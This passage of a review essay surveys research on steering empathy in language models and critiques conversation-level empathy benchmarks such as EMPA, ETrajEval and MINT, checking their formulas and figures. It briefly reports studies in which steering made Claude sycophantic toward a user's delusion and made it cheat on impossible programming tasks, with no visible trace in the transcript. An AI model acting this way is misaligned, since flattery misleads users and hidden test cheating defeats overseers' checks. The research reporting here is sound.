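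*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) looked for a direction for the willingness to set a task aside to help someone. In three small open models, the readings separated empathic from non-empathic texts almost perfectly. In Phi-3, they also correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings of how empathic its texts were, but there were only 12 texts. The other two models' readings of the same texts hardly correlated with those ratings (−0.06 and 0.18). Steering succeeded in 65 per cent of tests in one model and 62 per cent in another. The third responded well to steering towards empathy, but produced empty or repetitive text when steered away from it.

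Jisun found weaker control in open models, one of which Cadile had also tested. Steering towards affective empathy raised an automatic score in the three models by 26, 8 and 4 per cent of the normal difference between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Steering towards cognitive empathy had no measurable effect, but the measure was too crude to show one, because it could not reliably separate equally warm replies that showed different levels of understanding of the user. Cadile and Jisun both looked for an internal cause of empathic replies, so their results are relevant to empathy as a disposition. Jisun tested only single replies, so that study does not show whether any such cause helps a model adapt over a conversation.

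Steering can also test for a common statistical factor. If one internal cause produced all the signs of empathy, strengthening it should raise all of them. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, found separate directions for emotional reactions, interpretations of the user's situation, and questions that invite the user to say more. Steering towards questions lowered the scores for the other two in all three models they tested. In one model, the score for questions rose by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the score for emotional reactions fell by 0.225. The direction for interpretations also pointed partly away from the other two.

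This is evidence against a single factor within these models, though questions may have taken up space that sympathy would otherwise have filled. It does not rule out a factor that distinguishes one model from another. Some models could both ask more questions and express more sympathy than others, even if each model expresses less sympathy when it asks more questions.

Ha and colleagues also told the models to play different characters, which changed their empathy scores considerably. Only about 3 per cent of the resulting change in activations (measured by its squared size) lay within the space that the three directions define. This suggests that the three directions miss much of what such instructions do, although a small share is to be expected because playing a character changes much besides empathy.

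In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found directions for 171 emotion words, such as "loving" and "desperate". In eight test conversations, readings taken just before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with readings during the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings taken at the end of the user's message. The "loving" reading rose before the reply whatever emotion the user had expressed.

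Steering towards "loving" made Claude more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users when it should not. When a user believed their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally suggested coincidence and selective memory, but with strong steering it called the paintings a "profound gift". Steering away from "loving" made Claude harsher. So something inside a model that causes warm replies does not necessarily help it understand the user.

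Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate representations of the current speaker's emotions and the other person's. While Claude is replying, its representation of the user's emotions might partly serve as a belief about the user's hidden state. But a belief about emotions can leave it unclear what the user needs, since the exhausted man might want either comfort or advice. The researchers found no emotional state that stayed active throughout a conversation, though their methods could have missed one. Claude may instead retrieve the relevant information from the earlier text each time it writes.

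Some internal causes of behaviour are not visible in the transcript. Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks about 5 per cent of the time when researchers steered it away from "desperate", and about 70 per cent of the time when they steered it towards "desperate". In one example, its text showed no clear sign of emotion. A judge who read only that transcript would have missed the cause, but the experimenters could measure and change it.

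An inner feeling could be hidden even from Sofroniew and colleagues, who make no claim that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains why steering can't show that a model has feelings. A model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, and the representation can affect what the model writes because it helps to predict text. Evidence of the model's own emotion would require internal structure that tracks its own history and circumstances and that the emotion concepts in its training text don't fully explain.

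## How EMPA scores a conversation as movement towards relief

Zhang and colleagues score a system only on what it writes, without examining its activations. In EMPA, one language model plays a person in distress and the system under test tries to help. A judge model rates the replies at regular intervals, and formulas convert the ratings into movement through an abstract space in which one point represents relief. A reply gets credit for moving the person towards that point, so a very warm reply can get little if the person needed something else.

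All seven EMPA authors belong to the Echo team at Nature Select, a Chinese company that makes AI companions. The company is also called Natural Selection, according to an online profile, *natural selection shenzhen intelligent co ltd*. Its main product is EVE, an app with 3D AI girlfriends and boyfriends. In *$30 million*, a report for the games trade, 游茶妹儿 (2026) writes that the company has raised $30 million in total, from investors that include Alibaba and Ant Group. The report also gives EVE's announced launch date as March 2026, the same month as the EMPA paper.

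Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already used an earlier version of the scoring model in *Echo-N1* to test a companion model they had trained. Their model succeeded in 14 of 30 scenarios, compared with none for the general model they started from and four for Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial competitor. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how empathy is measured, although the EMPA leaderboard omits its model.

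### The simulated person and the director

The scenarios are based on long, real conversations that a team of paid workers collected. A language model picks out the passages in which someone needs empathy, and a manual check of 200 samples found it 91 per cent accurate. A model then extracts psychological features from these passages and invents a person and a crisis based on them.

One of these people is Lin Xiaoyue, who is 23 and has left her job to study for a postgraduate entrance exam. Her mock scores have stopped improving, and she wonders whether leaving was a mistake. Her persona card describes her childhood, her ambitions and the evening that brought on her crisis. It also ranks her needs. She most wants someone to recognise her determination, then to comfort her, and she hardly wants study advice at all. The card sets her "empathy threshold", or how easily she accepts support, at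 medium. Slogans such as "Hard work always pays off" irritate her, but a clumsy reply still helps if she senses that it is sincere.

A language model plays Lin, following the card throughout, and another acts as judge. *Echo-N1* withheld the judging criteria from the model playing the user, which made it harder for that model to collude with the judge. A fourth model, the director, reads the judge's summaries and decides what happens next. It can release one of Lin's memories, change how she behaves, alter the pace or end the conversation.

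The director makes conversations less predictable than a script would, but also harder to compare. The *Echo-N1* paper gives the example of a director that responds to the scores by making the user more defensive. If this happens to one system and not another, the two are tested on users who behave differently, even though both started from the same card.

### From a persona card to a starting deficit

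Before the conversation starts, the judge reads the card and rates the person's needs on three axes. The cognitive axis covers the need to have one's situation understood, the affective axis the need to have one's feelings recognised and accepted, and the proactive axis the need to regain the motivation and confidence to act. Zhang and colleagues cite Davis's questionnaire in support of this division, but the questionnaire has no scale for the proactive axis. Its closest scale, empathic concern, measures the helper's warmth, not the other person's confidence.

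Each of the three axes has three ratings from 0 to 3. Four of the nine ratings take off two points per level, and the three that measure how much the person wants help on each axis take off three. The other two ratings, how deeply she hides her emotions and how far her values are at stake, take off four per level because Zhang and colleagues think they determine whether support can reach her at all.

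Suppose the judge reads a card for the woman who has to speak at her mother's funeral. It rates her emotion as mild (−2) and understated (−4), and emotional support as a core need (−6), which makes −12 on the affective axis. If her ratings add up to −6 on the cognitive axis and −12 on the proactive one, her starting deficit is

P₀ = (−6, −12, −12)

with a length of

‖P₀‖ = √(6² + 12² + 12²) = 18

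Relief is the point (0, 0, 0), so she starts 18 units away from it. She would be an easy case for EMPA, whose scenarios average 32.3. The ideal direction for a reply points from her current state straight towards relief:

−P/‖P‖ = (6, 12, 12)/18 = (⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

Progress on the affective or proactive axis is therefore worth twice as much to her as the same progress on the cognitive axis.

### What a reply earns

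During the conversation, the judge rates the latest replies for both progress and harm on each axis, and has to quote the words behind each rating. A fixed key converts the ratings into points:

| Rating | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major progress | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Modest progress | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Modest harm | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Severe harm | −4 | −5 | −5 |

Modest progress on the affective axis means acknowledging a feeling that the person has expressed, and major progress means identifying one that she hasn't expressed. EMPA deducts more points for harm than it adds for progress because Zhang and colleagues expect harm to damage trust and make later progress harder. That is a sensible argument for a heavier penalty, but it doesn't establish whether EMPA should deduct five points or ten for severe harm.

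The points on the three axes form a vector, v. Its effect is the part of it that lies along the ideal direction, which mathematicians call a projection:

ΔE = v · (−P/‖P‖) = ‖v‖ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reply's direction and the ideal one. Zhang and colleagues call ΔE "effective work" and its total over a conversation "energy". Three possible first replies to the woman would score as follows:

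| Reply | v | ΔE |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe you can't write it because it would be about a mother you never had." (a new insight) | (3, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| "Of course you feel relieved, and it was kind of you to consider speaking." (modest validation and affirmation) | (0, 1, 1) | 1.33 |
| "You're so strong, and your mother would be proud." (formulaic comfort) | (0, −2, −2) | −2.67 |

The second reply scores higher than the insight because it addresses what she needs most. Adding up the points would have put the insight ahead, three to two. The third reply cancels the progress from two replies like the second. Its score would be even lower if it were judged "performative" empathy, because the rubric then requires a penalty on all three axes, giving v = (−2, −2, −2) and ΔE = −3.33.

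After each rating, the formulas update the person's state:

P(t) = P(t−1) + v(t)

This equation contains no term for what the person says. If the woman answered "That's no use to me", her state would change only if the judge took her answer into account when rating the replies. The "user state" is a running total of the judge's ratings of the system's replies, and "relief" means the total has reached zero. In terms of Barrett-Lennard's cycle, the judge observes the empathy the system expresses and has to infer whether the person received it.

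The update also produces odd results once a need has been met. Two insights bring the woman's cognitive deficit to zero, and a third takes it to +3. Her state is then (3, −12, −12), so the ideal direction is now negative on the cognitive axis. A fourth insight would earn −0.52, which might be fair if she has had enough analysis. But a reply that ignored her main point, and so got −2 on the cognitive axis, would earn +0.35. Stopping each axis at zero would prevent this, but the published update has no such limit.

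### When a conversation succeeds

Zhang and colleagues count a conversation as a success if its total energy passes a threshold and at least one of two further conditions holds. In symbols, with E for the total energy:

success = (E > energy threshold) and (‖P‖ < distance threshold or average cos θ > alignment threshold)

The first condition is that the person ends up close to relief. The second is that the replies have on average pointed in the right direction, even if she is still far from relief. Zhang and colleagues include this second condition for people with deep trauma, who could not reach relief in a single conversation.

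The EMPA paper says that the energy requirement prevents false successes, in which someone drifts close to relief without much help. Under the paper's own formulas this can hardly happen, because the state moves only when the judge rates a reply, and a reply's energy is never less than the distance by which it brings the person closer. A person who has gone from 18 units away to 2 must have received at least 16 units of energy. The requirement therefore matters mainly for the second route, where it stops a system from succeeding with one or two well-aimed replies.

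For comparing systems, Zhang and colleagues use a continuous score:

final score = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.4 × stability

Each part is the average of three measures. Outcome combines relief (the share of the starting distance removed), total energy and the plain sum of points. The last two are measured relative to the starting distance so that hard cases don't put a system at a disadvantage. Efficiency combines energy per turn, the average projection and the directness of the path. Stability combines the average cos θ, the share of turns with a positive effect and the rate of penalties.

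The *Echo-N1* paper argued against fixed weights like these because different uses require different strengths. It suggested giving the most weight to stability in a crisis and to outcome in long-term companionship. EMPA keeps the same fixed weights and publishes a ranking.

### The results of March 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on 30 of their scenarios, ten for each axis, with half the simulated users highly resistant to support.

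| Model | Final score | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 107.19 | 113.04 | 121.40 | 94.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.77 | 104.10 | 103.50 | 93.58 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 Pro | 97.62 | 102.21 | 97.32 | 93.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.73 | 102.30 | 69.68 | 89.70 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89.58 | 101.65 | 81.63 | 81.49 |
| Seed 2.0 | 87.62 | 104.07 | 59.84 | 85.05 |
| Kimi k2-0905 | 86.20 | 99.04 | 70.34 | 81.29 |
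| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.12 | 101.17 | 59.74 | 81.75 |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 78.44 | 94.26 | 57.44 | 73.12 |
| Seed 1.6 | 43.12 | 41.50 | 20.95 | 55.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.55 | 37.67 | 13.47 | 51.98 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33.73 | 31.44 | 23.16 | 41.30 |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.24 | 27.44 | 19.36 | 38.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.29 | 0.99 | 27.52 | 20.98 |

The 35-point drop between DeepSeek Chat V3 and Seed 1.6 is too large to depend on the details of the weighting. Zhang and colleagues also see a break after the top three, which they attribute to a qualitative difference in how the models empathise. That break comes mostly from the efficiency scores. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.9 points, but would lead by only 1.7 if the score were based equally on outcome and stability, without efficiency.

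Seed 2.0 reached almost the same outcome score as Gemini 3 Pro Preview but came sixth because it was slow. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "safe stagnation", in which a model keeps soothing the user because that carries little risk. This would be a fault for some users, but a bereaved person may prefer to move towards relief slowly. The persona cards rank people's needs but don't record how quickly they want to move.

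Efficiency is also the least well founded of the three parts. When the judge rates every turn, energy per turn and the average projection are the same number by definition, so efficiency counts it twice. To convert this number to a 100-point scale, Zhang and colleagues divide it by a "theoretical maximum" of 3.46, which assumes that a reply can earn at most two points per axis. Their scoring key awards up to three, so the true maximum is √27, or 5.20, and replies in one of their experiments earned up to 5.19. Using the correct figure would cut both measures by a third for every model. Models would keep their order on these measures, but efficiency would have less influence on the final ranking.

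The mistake explains how a model can score 121.40 for efficiency. The third measure, directness, can't exceed 100, so Claude 4.6 Opus must have averaged a ΔE of at least 4.6 out of a possible 5.2. That average requires the highest progress rating on most axes at most steps, and would bring a typical user to relief in about seven steps. The highest ratings are for changing how someone understands a problem, finding a feeling they have not expressed and removing a deep psychological barrier. Few therapists would expect to do all of this in reply after reply. The judge's scores were probably too high, even though its instructions describe negative scores as the norm.

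For the models at the bottom of the table, the scores do not match the published scale for relief. That scale runs from −1 (0 points) to 1 (100 points), so a conversation that changes nothing should get 50. According to Zhang and colleagues, average relief for Llama 3.1 8B was near zero. It should therefore get about 50 points for relief and at least 16.7 for outcome, but its outcome score is 0.99. Perhaps the scoring program gave no points for zero relief. If so, the weakest models' final scores are too low by up to 6.7 points, and the top models' scores are hardly affected.

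Zhang and colleagues describe the 30 scenarios as a stress test in which 86.7 per cent of cases are hard or extreme. Their appendix lists 5 extreme, 11 hard, 10 medium and 4 easy cases, so 53 per cent are hard or extreme. The 86.7 per cent figure also includes the medium cases, as the *Echo-N1* paper correctly states for a set with the same numbers.

Findings about particular kinds of user are uncertain because they rest on so few scenarios. Zhang and colleagues report that only Claude 4.6 Opus stayed above 105 with resistant users who mainly wanted emotional support. They also suggest starting with understanding when a user is resistant, because scores fell least with resistant users whose main need was cognitive. If the resistant users were spread evenly over the axes, each of these results comes from about five scenarios. Each result for an area of life, such as careers or values, comes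 from exactly five. The leaderboard gives no margins of error, so gaps such as the 2.2 points between second and third place may be due to chance.

### How much the order of replies matters

Since each rating simply adds to the last state, the state at the end of the conversation is

P(T) = P₀ + v(1) + v(2) + … + v(T)

Reordering a set of ratings doesn't change the end point. It also doesn't change four of the nine measures: the relief, the sum of points, the directness of the path and the rate of penalties. The other five depend on the order only because the ideal direction shifts as the person's needs change.

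This turning could matter a good deal in principle. The insight that earned 1.00 at the start of the woman's conversation would earn 3.00 if her emotional and proactive needs had already been met. Zhang and colleagues praise the leading models for attending to feelings first and then moving on to understanding and action.

In practice the formulas hardly reward it. Suppose the woman receives twelve replies like the second in the earlier table and two insights, which together bring her exactly to relief. The system could offer the insights last or first:

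| | Insights last | Insights first |
|---|---|---|
| Final distance from relief | 0 | 0 |
| Total energy | 18.64 | 18.49 |
| Average cos θ | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Final score | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Reversing the conversation changes the energy by less than 1 per cent. Average alignment changes more, and is higher when the insights come first, because once her smallest need is met, every later reply points exactly in the ideal direction. Training a system on the final score would therefore slightly favour analysing first and comforting afterwards.

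The example assumes that the judge would give the same ratings in either order. A good judge would not, because it reads each reply in light of the earlier conversation and might rate an insight as cold if it came before any sympathy. The rubric also makes scores depend explicitly on history in one case, on the affective axis, where a first formulaic reply loses two points but repeated formulas lose five. The order affects when the conversation stops and what the director does as well.

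EMPA therefore accounts for the course of a conversation mainly through the judge, which rates replies in context, and much less through the geometry. This is close to the modest version of the whole-conversation claim, that a rater needs the earlier turns to judge a reply. The bolder version is that later turns can change the value of earlier ones, but EMPA never revises an earlier rating. Rogers's facilitator suggested "angry" and then "dissatisfied" before finding "disappointed", and EMPA would have kept any penalty for the first two words.

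### Changing the person, and flattering them

Zhang and colleagues tested the score by changing one thing at a time. In the persona test described earlier, they reversed some of the user's priorities without changing the reply, and ΔE usually fell. The average fall was 1.22. It was still 1.17 when they averaged the changes within each case first, so a few cases with many replies do not explain it.

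Some of this fall comes from how the score is calculated. A person's priorities help set the starting deficit, so changing them also changes the ideal direction. If emotional support became irrelevant to the woman, her affective deficit would shrink from −12 to −6. The reply that scored 1.33 would then score 1.22, even if the judge's ratings stayed the same.

A comparison in the same experiment suggests that this happened often. Zhang and colleagues also combined the judge's ratings into a plain weighted score, without the projection. That score stayed the same in 44.2 per cent of pairs and had a median change of zero, while ΔE stayed the same in only 3.2 per cent. So in many pairs the judge seems to have rated the reply much the same for a person with different needs, and the change in ΔE came from the formula. The formula is meant to take people's priorities into account, but the test can't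 show that the judge understands how those priorities change a reply's effect.

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with deliberately hollow ones: gushing sympathy, motivational slogans, or psychological jargon that read too much into what the user had said. ΔE fell in 81.6 per cent of cases, by 4.36 on average (median 4.68). The rubric already required the judge to penalise such replies on all three axes, so the result shows that the judge usually follows its instructions, but it is weak evidence of how the judge would score a kind of flattery that the instructions don't describe. About 15 of the hollow replies scored higher than the originals.

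The plain weighted score caught the hollow replies slightly more often than the full method:

| Method | Fell after persona change | Average change | Fell after flattery | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% | −1.22 | 81.6% | −4.36 |
| Ratings without projection | 46.2% | −0.09 | 85.9% | −0.36 |
| Direct judge, or size of v alone | 29.1% | −0.25 | 25.5% | +1.65 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full method is more sensitive because its average changes are larger. But the methods use different scales, and multiplying any score by ten would make its average change ten times larger. The percentages are a fairer comparison. The projection has a clear advantage in these when the person changes, as its design would suggest, but none when the reply becomes hollow, so it is the rubric that detects flattery.

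The last row has two labels because Zhang and colleagues describe the same figures in two ways. In their table, the figures are scores from a language model that judged replies directly, without a rubric. In their text, the figures are the size of v, regardless of its direction. If the table is right, the result is valuable because it shows that a judge without a rubric tends to give higher scores to hollow replies, and that the rubric corrects this. If the text is right, the result is almost meaningless, because the size of a vector ignores whether its points are positive or negative. A modest (0, 1, 1) has a size of 1.41 and a heavily penalised (−2, −2, −2) has a size of 3.46, so heavily penalising a reply for flattery would raise its score.

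### Asking people to play the part

All these tests compare the judge's ratings with one another or with what the researchers expected. To find out whether people would agree with the judge, Zhang and colleagues ran a small pilot in which human raters read a persona card until they could answer as that person. The raters then judged in the first person whether each reply would make them feel understood and supported, which is a better question than whether it looks good to an observer.

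The raters disagreed too much for their scores to serve as a standard. They found it hard to imagine being an elite climber, someone with a rare disease or a person full of self-loathing, and fell back on stereotypes. Their own values and moods also affected their ratings. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the pilot as exploratory and rely on the controlled tests.

The judge model also has to answer for someone else. It may do this more consistently than people, but consistently applying a stereotype would not make its answers accurate. The description of the rubric refers to a reliability analysis in the experiments, but there isn't one. The best available evidence comes from the *Echo-N1* paper, where the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it had to choose the better of two empathic replies, and to make the same choice with their order reversed, it agreed with the labels 89 per cent of the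 time, or 92 per cent when another model, Kimi K2, had written the replies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had also helped to write and grade the replies in the training data behind that experiment, and picking the better of two replies is easier than deciding whether one deserves +1 or +3. If EMPA used the same judge, then Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came fourth, also rated its own replies.

Zhang and colleagues say that reliable human scores would have to come from people who match each persona, and that finding such people is rarely realistic. That may be true of elite climbers with a particular childhood, but it is much less true of Lin Xiaoyue, since many people in their twenties are preparing for an entrance exam and could say whether a reply would have helped.

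## Other things that can be tracked across a conversation

EMPA tracks a running total of a judge's ratings. Other researchers have tracked how the user feels, which tactics the system uses, how well it notices danger, or how much the two sides differ in their understanding.

### The user's mood, judged from the words

In *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, Tan, Xiong and colleagues score a system by how its user's mood changes over a long conversation. Their test, ETrajEval, contains 328 distressing situations, such as burnout or a bereavement, and 1,152 events that could make them worse. For example, someone who regrets his choices in life might have to hear about more successful peers at a family gathering.

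Tan and colleagues tested 18 models on 118 of the situations. GPT-4o played the user for about 40 turns and was told of zero, one or three such events during the conversation. The system under test had to infer from the user's messages that something had happened. It also received a role, such as a counsellor who helps people reinterpret their troubles, so the results partly depend on how well it follows instructions.

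A separate model then gave each user message a score *s* from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Tan and colleagues treat these scores as a first-order Markov process, in which the next emotion depends only on the present one and not on anything earlier. They define three measures:

- Baseline Emotional Level is the average score.
- Emotional Trajectory Volatility (ETV) compares how often users move up from one level to another with how often they move back down, and gives more weight to moves from low levels. Despite the name, a higher value is meant to be better.
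- Emotional Centroid Position is a pair of numbers, the average emotion before a turn and the average emotion after it.

The Markov model does little work in the end. A single conversation is too short to give good estimates of the probability of each move, so the extended version of the paper (2025) treats every score as a state of its own. ETV then becomes

ETV = (1/T) × Σ (1 − s(t−1)) × (s(t) − s(t−1))

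where T is the number of turns. With a little algebra, this is the same as

ETV = [(1 − s(0))² − (1 − s(T))² + Σ (s(t) − s(t−1))²] / 2T

The first two terms depend only on where the user starts and finishes. The last is the sum of the squared changes in between, so it grows whether the mood goes up or down. A user whose mood swings from 0.3 to 0.7 and back therefore adds 0.16 to the sum in the first formula, and another 0.16 with each further swing, while a user who stays at 0.3 adds nothing. Tan and colleagues want ETV to show a rapid and stable improvement, but instability also increases it.

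The gap between the centroid's two numbers is (s(T) − s(0))/T, the net change in mood per turn. Tan and colleagues interpret this gap as emotional consistency, but a steady rise and a series of large swings between the same two points would give the same value.

In English, Kimi-K2-Preview had the highest average mood, at 49.0 out of 100, just ahead of ChatGPT-4o-Latest at 48.9. Mistral-3.2-24B came last with 33.9. Kimi also had the highest ETV, at 22.9. The published ETV figures are probably sums over the conversation rather than averages, which would not change the ranking. If 22.9 were an average, the user's mood would have to jump by about two thirds of the 100-point scale in a typical turn.

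Nearly all the models scored higher in English than in Chinese. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in the models' ability, but it may come from the scoring model, which matched human labels on 90 per cent of English dialogues and only 75 per cent of Chinese ones. Even these figures come from fairly easy cases, since the researchers removed neutral messages and kept only those on which all the labels agreed.

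The scoring model also assumes that the user's mood improves over the conversation, which is what the test is supposed to find out. To reduce the influence of a user's personality, it uses several possible moods the user might have had before each message. Tan and colleagues draw these from a distribution that starts out negative and drifts towards neutral, because they expect good support to have that effect. The assumption is the same for every system, so it may distort the shape of the curves more than the ranking.

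A user's mood can also improve without the user being understood. Of the strategies that Tan and colleagues assigned, diverting the user's attention raised mood fastest in both languages. A system could have cheered up the woman who had a eulogy to write by asking about her holidays. Her last message, "OK, thanks, I'll think of something," would probably get a positive score.

### A mood the simulated user reports

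Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, get around the problem of polite messages by having the simulated user report its own mood. The team, at the Chinese company Tencent, gives a language model a character, a background, a goal and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent. After each reply, the model reasons about how this person would feel and updates a number:

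e(t) = f(character and situation, conversation so far, e(t−1))

It decides what to write only after that, so the user can thank the system while the number falls. Despite the title, the method requires a model only to simulate feelings.

A system's score is the final value of e, averaged over 100 scenarios. Of 18 models, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored highest, with 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. Versions with the same name can therefore score very differently, and EMPA's low score for "ChatGPT-4o" could be due to the version tested as much as to the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Arena, a general leaderboard based on users' preferences, but fourth here, with 62.9.

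To check the scores, Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared them with 12 statements from Barrett-Lennard's Relationship Inventory and found a correlation of 0.82. They had DeepSeek-V3 play the user, write the user's private thoughts, and then rate how well those thoughts matched the statements, so no client filled in the inventory. The scores also had a correlation of 0.79 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings of how natural, attentive and comforting the conversations were. These results show that the model is consistent with itself, which could be true even if it simulated people's reactions inaccurately.

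Two other checks are more independent. The rankings of ten systems correlated at 0.84 to 0.94 when different models played the user. Four people read 100 dialogue contexts and predicted whether the user's mood would rise or fall. They agreed with the simulated user 85 per cent of the time on average, and with one another 79 per cent of the time. But they judged only the direction of the change, and the leaderboard depends on its size.

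The method records a mood for every turn but scores only the last one. A system that upset a user for nine turns and then made amends would score the same as one that helped from the start, if both users ended in the same mood. This could be fair if people care mostly about how they feel afterwards, but it ignores most of how their mood changed during the conversation.

Simulated users may also be easier to help than real ones. *CounselTraj* (Qi and Inaba, 2026) compared counselling dialogues written by language models with transcripts and role-plays involving human counsellors. In the human sessions, clients began with short messages, opened up in the middle, and said less again towards the end. Model-written clients described their problems at length at the start and then gradually wrote less. They also expressed more positive emotion and asked for advice more often. In most of these dialogues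 a model wrote both sides, so a simulated user given a hidden intention might behave more realistically. But if simulated users volunteer what they need, a test will underestimate the value of a system's ability to find it out.

Pang, Kennington and Kawahara (2026), in *Closing the Affective Loop*, tracked the emotions of real people and of the robot listening to them. They used a word list to score how pleasant, aroused and dominant each side's language was. They measured alignment as the cosine of the angle between the person's emotion and the change in the robot's emotion when it replied, and distress recovery as how much less negative the person's next message was. Giving the robot both sides' emotion scores before it replied raised average alignment from 0.05 to 0.17, and raised the share of negative messages followed by some recovery from 72 to 100 per cent.

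Only five people took part, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The recovery rates would probably be high with any robot, because an unusually negative message is likely to be followed by a less negative one whatever the listener does. Participants rated the better-aligned robot slightly lower for understanding them (5.2 against 5.4 out of 7).

### The system's own moves

A system's tactics are easier to observe than a user's mood. Zhan and colleagues measured the probability that a supporter repeats a tactic in the next reply, which they call stickiness. It was about twice as high for the language models they studied as for human supporters.

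Measures of similarity in meaning don't detect this kind of repetition because they compare the content of replies rather than what the replies do for the person. Suppose a system tells a tired night-shift worker, "Try a short walk before bed," and then, "Ask your manager for fewer nights." Both replies are advice, though their content differs. "You're worn out from working nights" and "How long have you been working nights?" are closer in content, but the first acknowledges a feeling and the second invites the person to say more. BERTScore, a common measure of this type, was nearly the same for consecutive human replies (0.87) and consecutive model replies (0.86).

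Overlap in word pairs between consecutive replies, a simple measure, was 0.02 for humans and 0.09 to 0.12 for the models, so Zhan and colleagues' description of the repetition as "invisible to standard similarity metrics" is too strong. However, this measure detects repeated phrases, and a system could repeat a tactic in different words every time.

Stickiness is also an imperfect measure, because it rises when replies contain more tactics. If every reply contained a random half of the ten tactics, stickiness would be 0.5 even though the system never took its last reply into account. Zhan and colleagues measured a stickiness of 0.27 for human replies, which averaged 21 words and two tactics and would score at least 0.20 by chance. Two small models they tested wrote replies of 70 to 75 words with about 4.5 tactics, which would score at least 0.45 by chance, and their measured stickiness was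 0.51 and 0.57. A large part of the gap between the models and people may therefore come from the models using more tactics in each reply.

It is probably not the whole explanation. For each tactic, Zhan and colleagues also compared how often it appeared after a reply that contained it with how often it appeared after one that did not. The difference was much larger for the models than for people. The models also relied heavily on a few tactics, giving advice in 64 to 89 per cent of replies. They asked questions in 25 to 34 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for human supporters.

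To reduce the repetition, Zhan and colleagues developed a training method called MINT. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out several replies and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. A program labels the tactic in each sentence and calculates what share of the reply each tactic takes up. The reward is the sum of a score for empathic quality and a score for novelty:

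D = Σ Q(k) × log(Q(k) / P(k))

Q(k) is the share of tactic k in the new reply, and P(k) is its share in the previous one. The formula, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives 0 if the two replies use the same mix of tactics. If the previous reply had two sentences of validation and one of advice, a new reply of three questions would score about 2.5, using the small correction that Zhan and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. The method rescales both scores before adding them, so that neither dominates.

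Zhan and colleagues trained versions of the Qwen3 model with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then had a judge model rate the empathy of their replies from 1 to 5:

| Method | Empathy (1.7B) | Stickiness (1.7B) | Empathy (4B) | Stickiness (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be empathic | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| List of tactics and past use in the prompt | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Training for quality | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
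| Training for quality and novelty (MINT) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Training for quality and breadth | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |

Training for quality produced most of the gain in empathy but also made the models more repetitive. Adding novelty undid that increase in repetition. In the smaller model it only returned stickiness to its starting level, and telling the models which tactics they had already used reduced repetition at least as much. MINT's advantage is that it combines high ratings with less repetition.

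When training rewarded variety within a single reply (last row), the models put nearly all the tactics, including self-disclosure, into each reply and began to shift attention to themselves. On a five-point scale for this fault, the smaller model's score rose from 1.07 to 3.60 and the larger one's from 1.08 to 4.23.

The human supporters, who varied their tactics most, got the lowest empathy rating, at 2.90. They may not have been very good, or the judge may give higher ratings to long replies that state sympathy explicitly. That bias would also inflate the scores for MINT, whose replies averaged 170 words. In the test, each reply followed a human supporter's earlier messages rather than the model's own, so it is unclear whether MINT would keep varying its tactics when its own replies shaped the conversation.

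### Clinical components, turn by turn

Thousands of people protested when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and many complained that newer models lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this complaint by splitting psychological safety into six components and scoring each at every turn.

The study used 14 scripted conversations of ten user messages each, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each conversation was run five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies in total. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 10, using the earlier messages as context.

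| Component | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Empathy hardly differed between the models. The newer ones were better at detecting that someone was in danger but also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Reliability, which covers factual accuracy and suitable referrals, fell slightly. Keeman and Keeman's weighted total of the six components did not differ significantly (p = 0.58) because the changes largely cancelled out.

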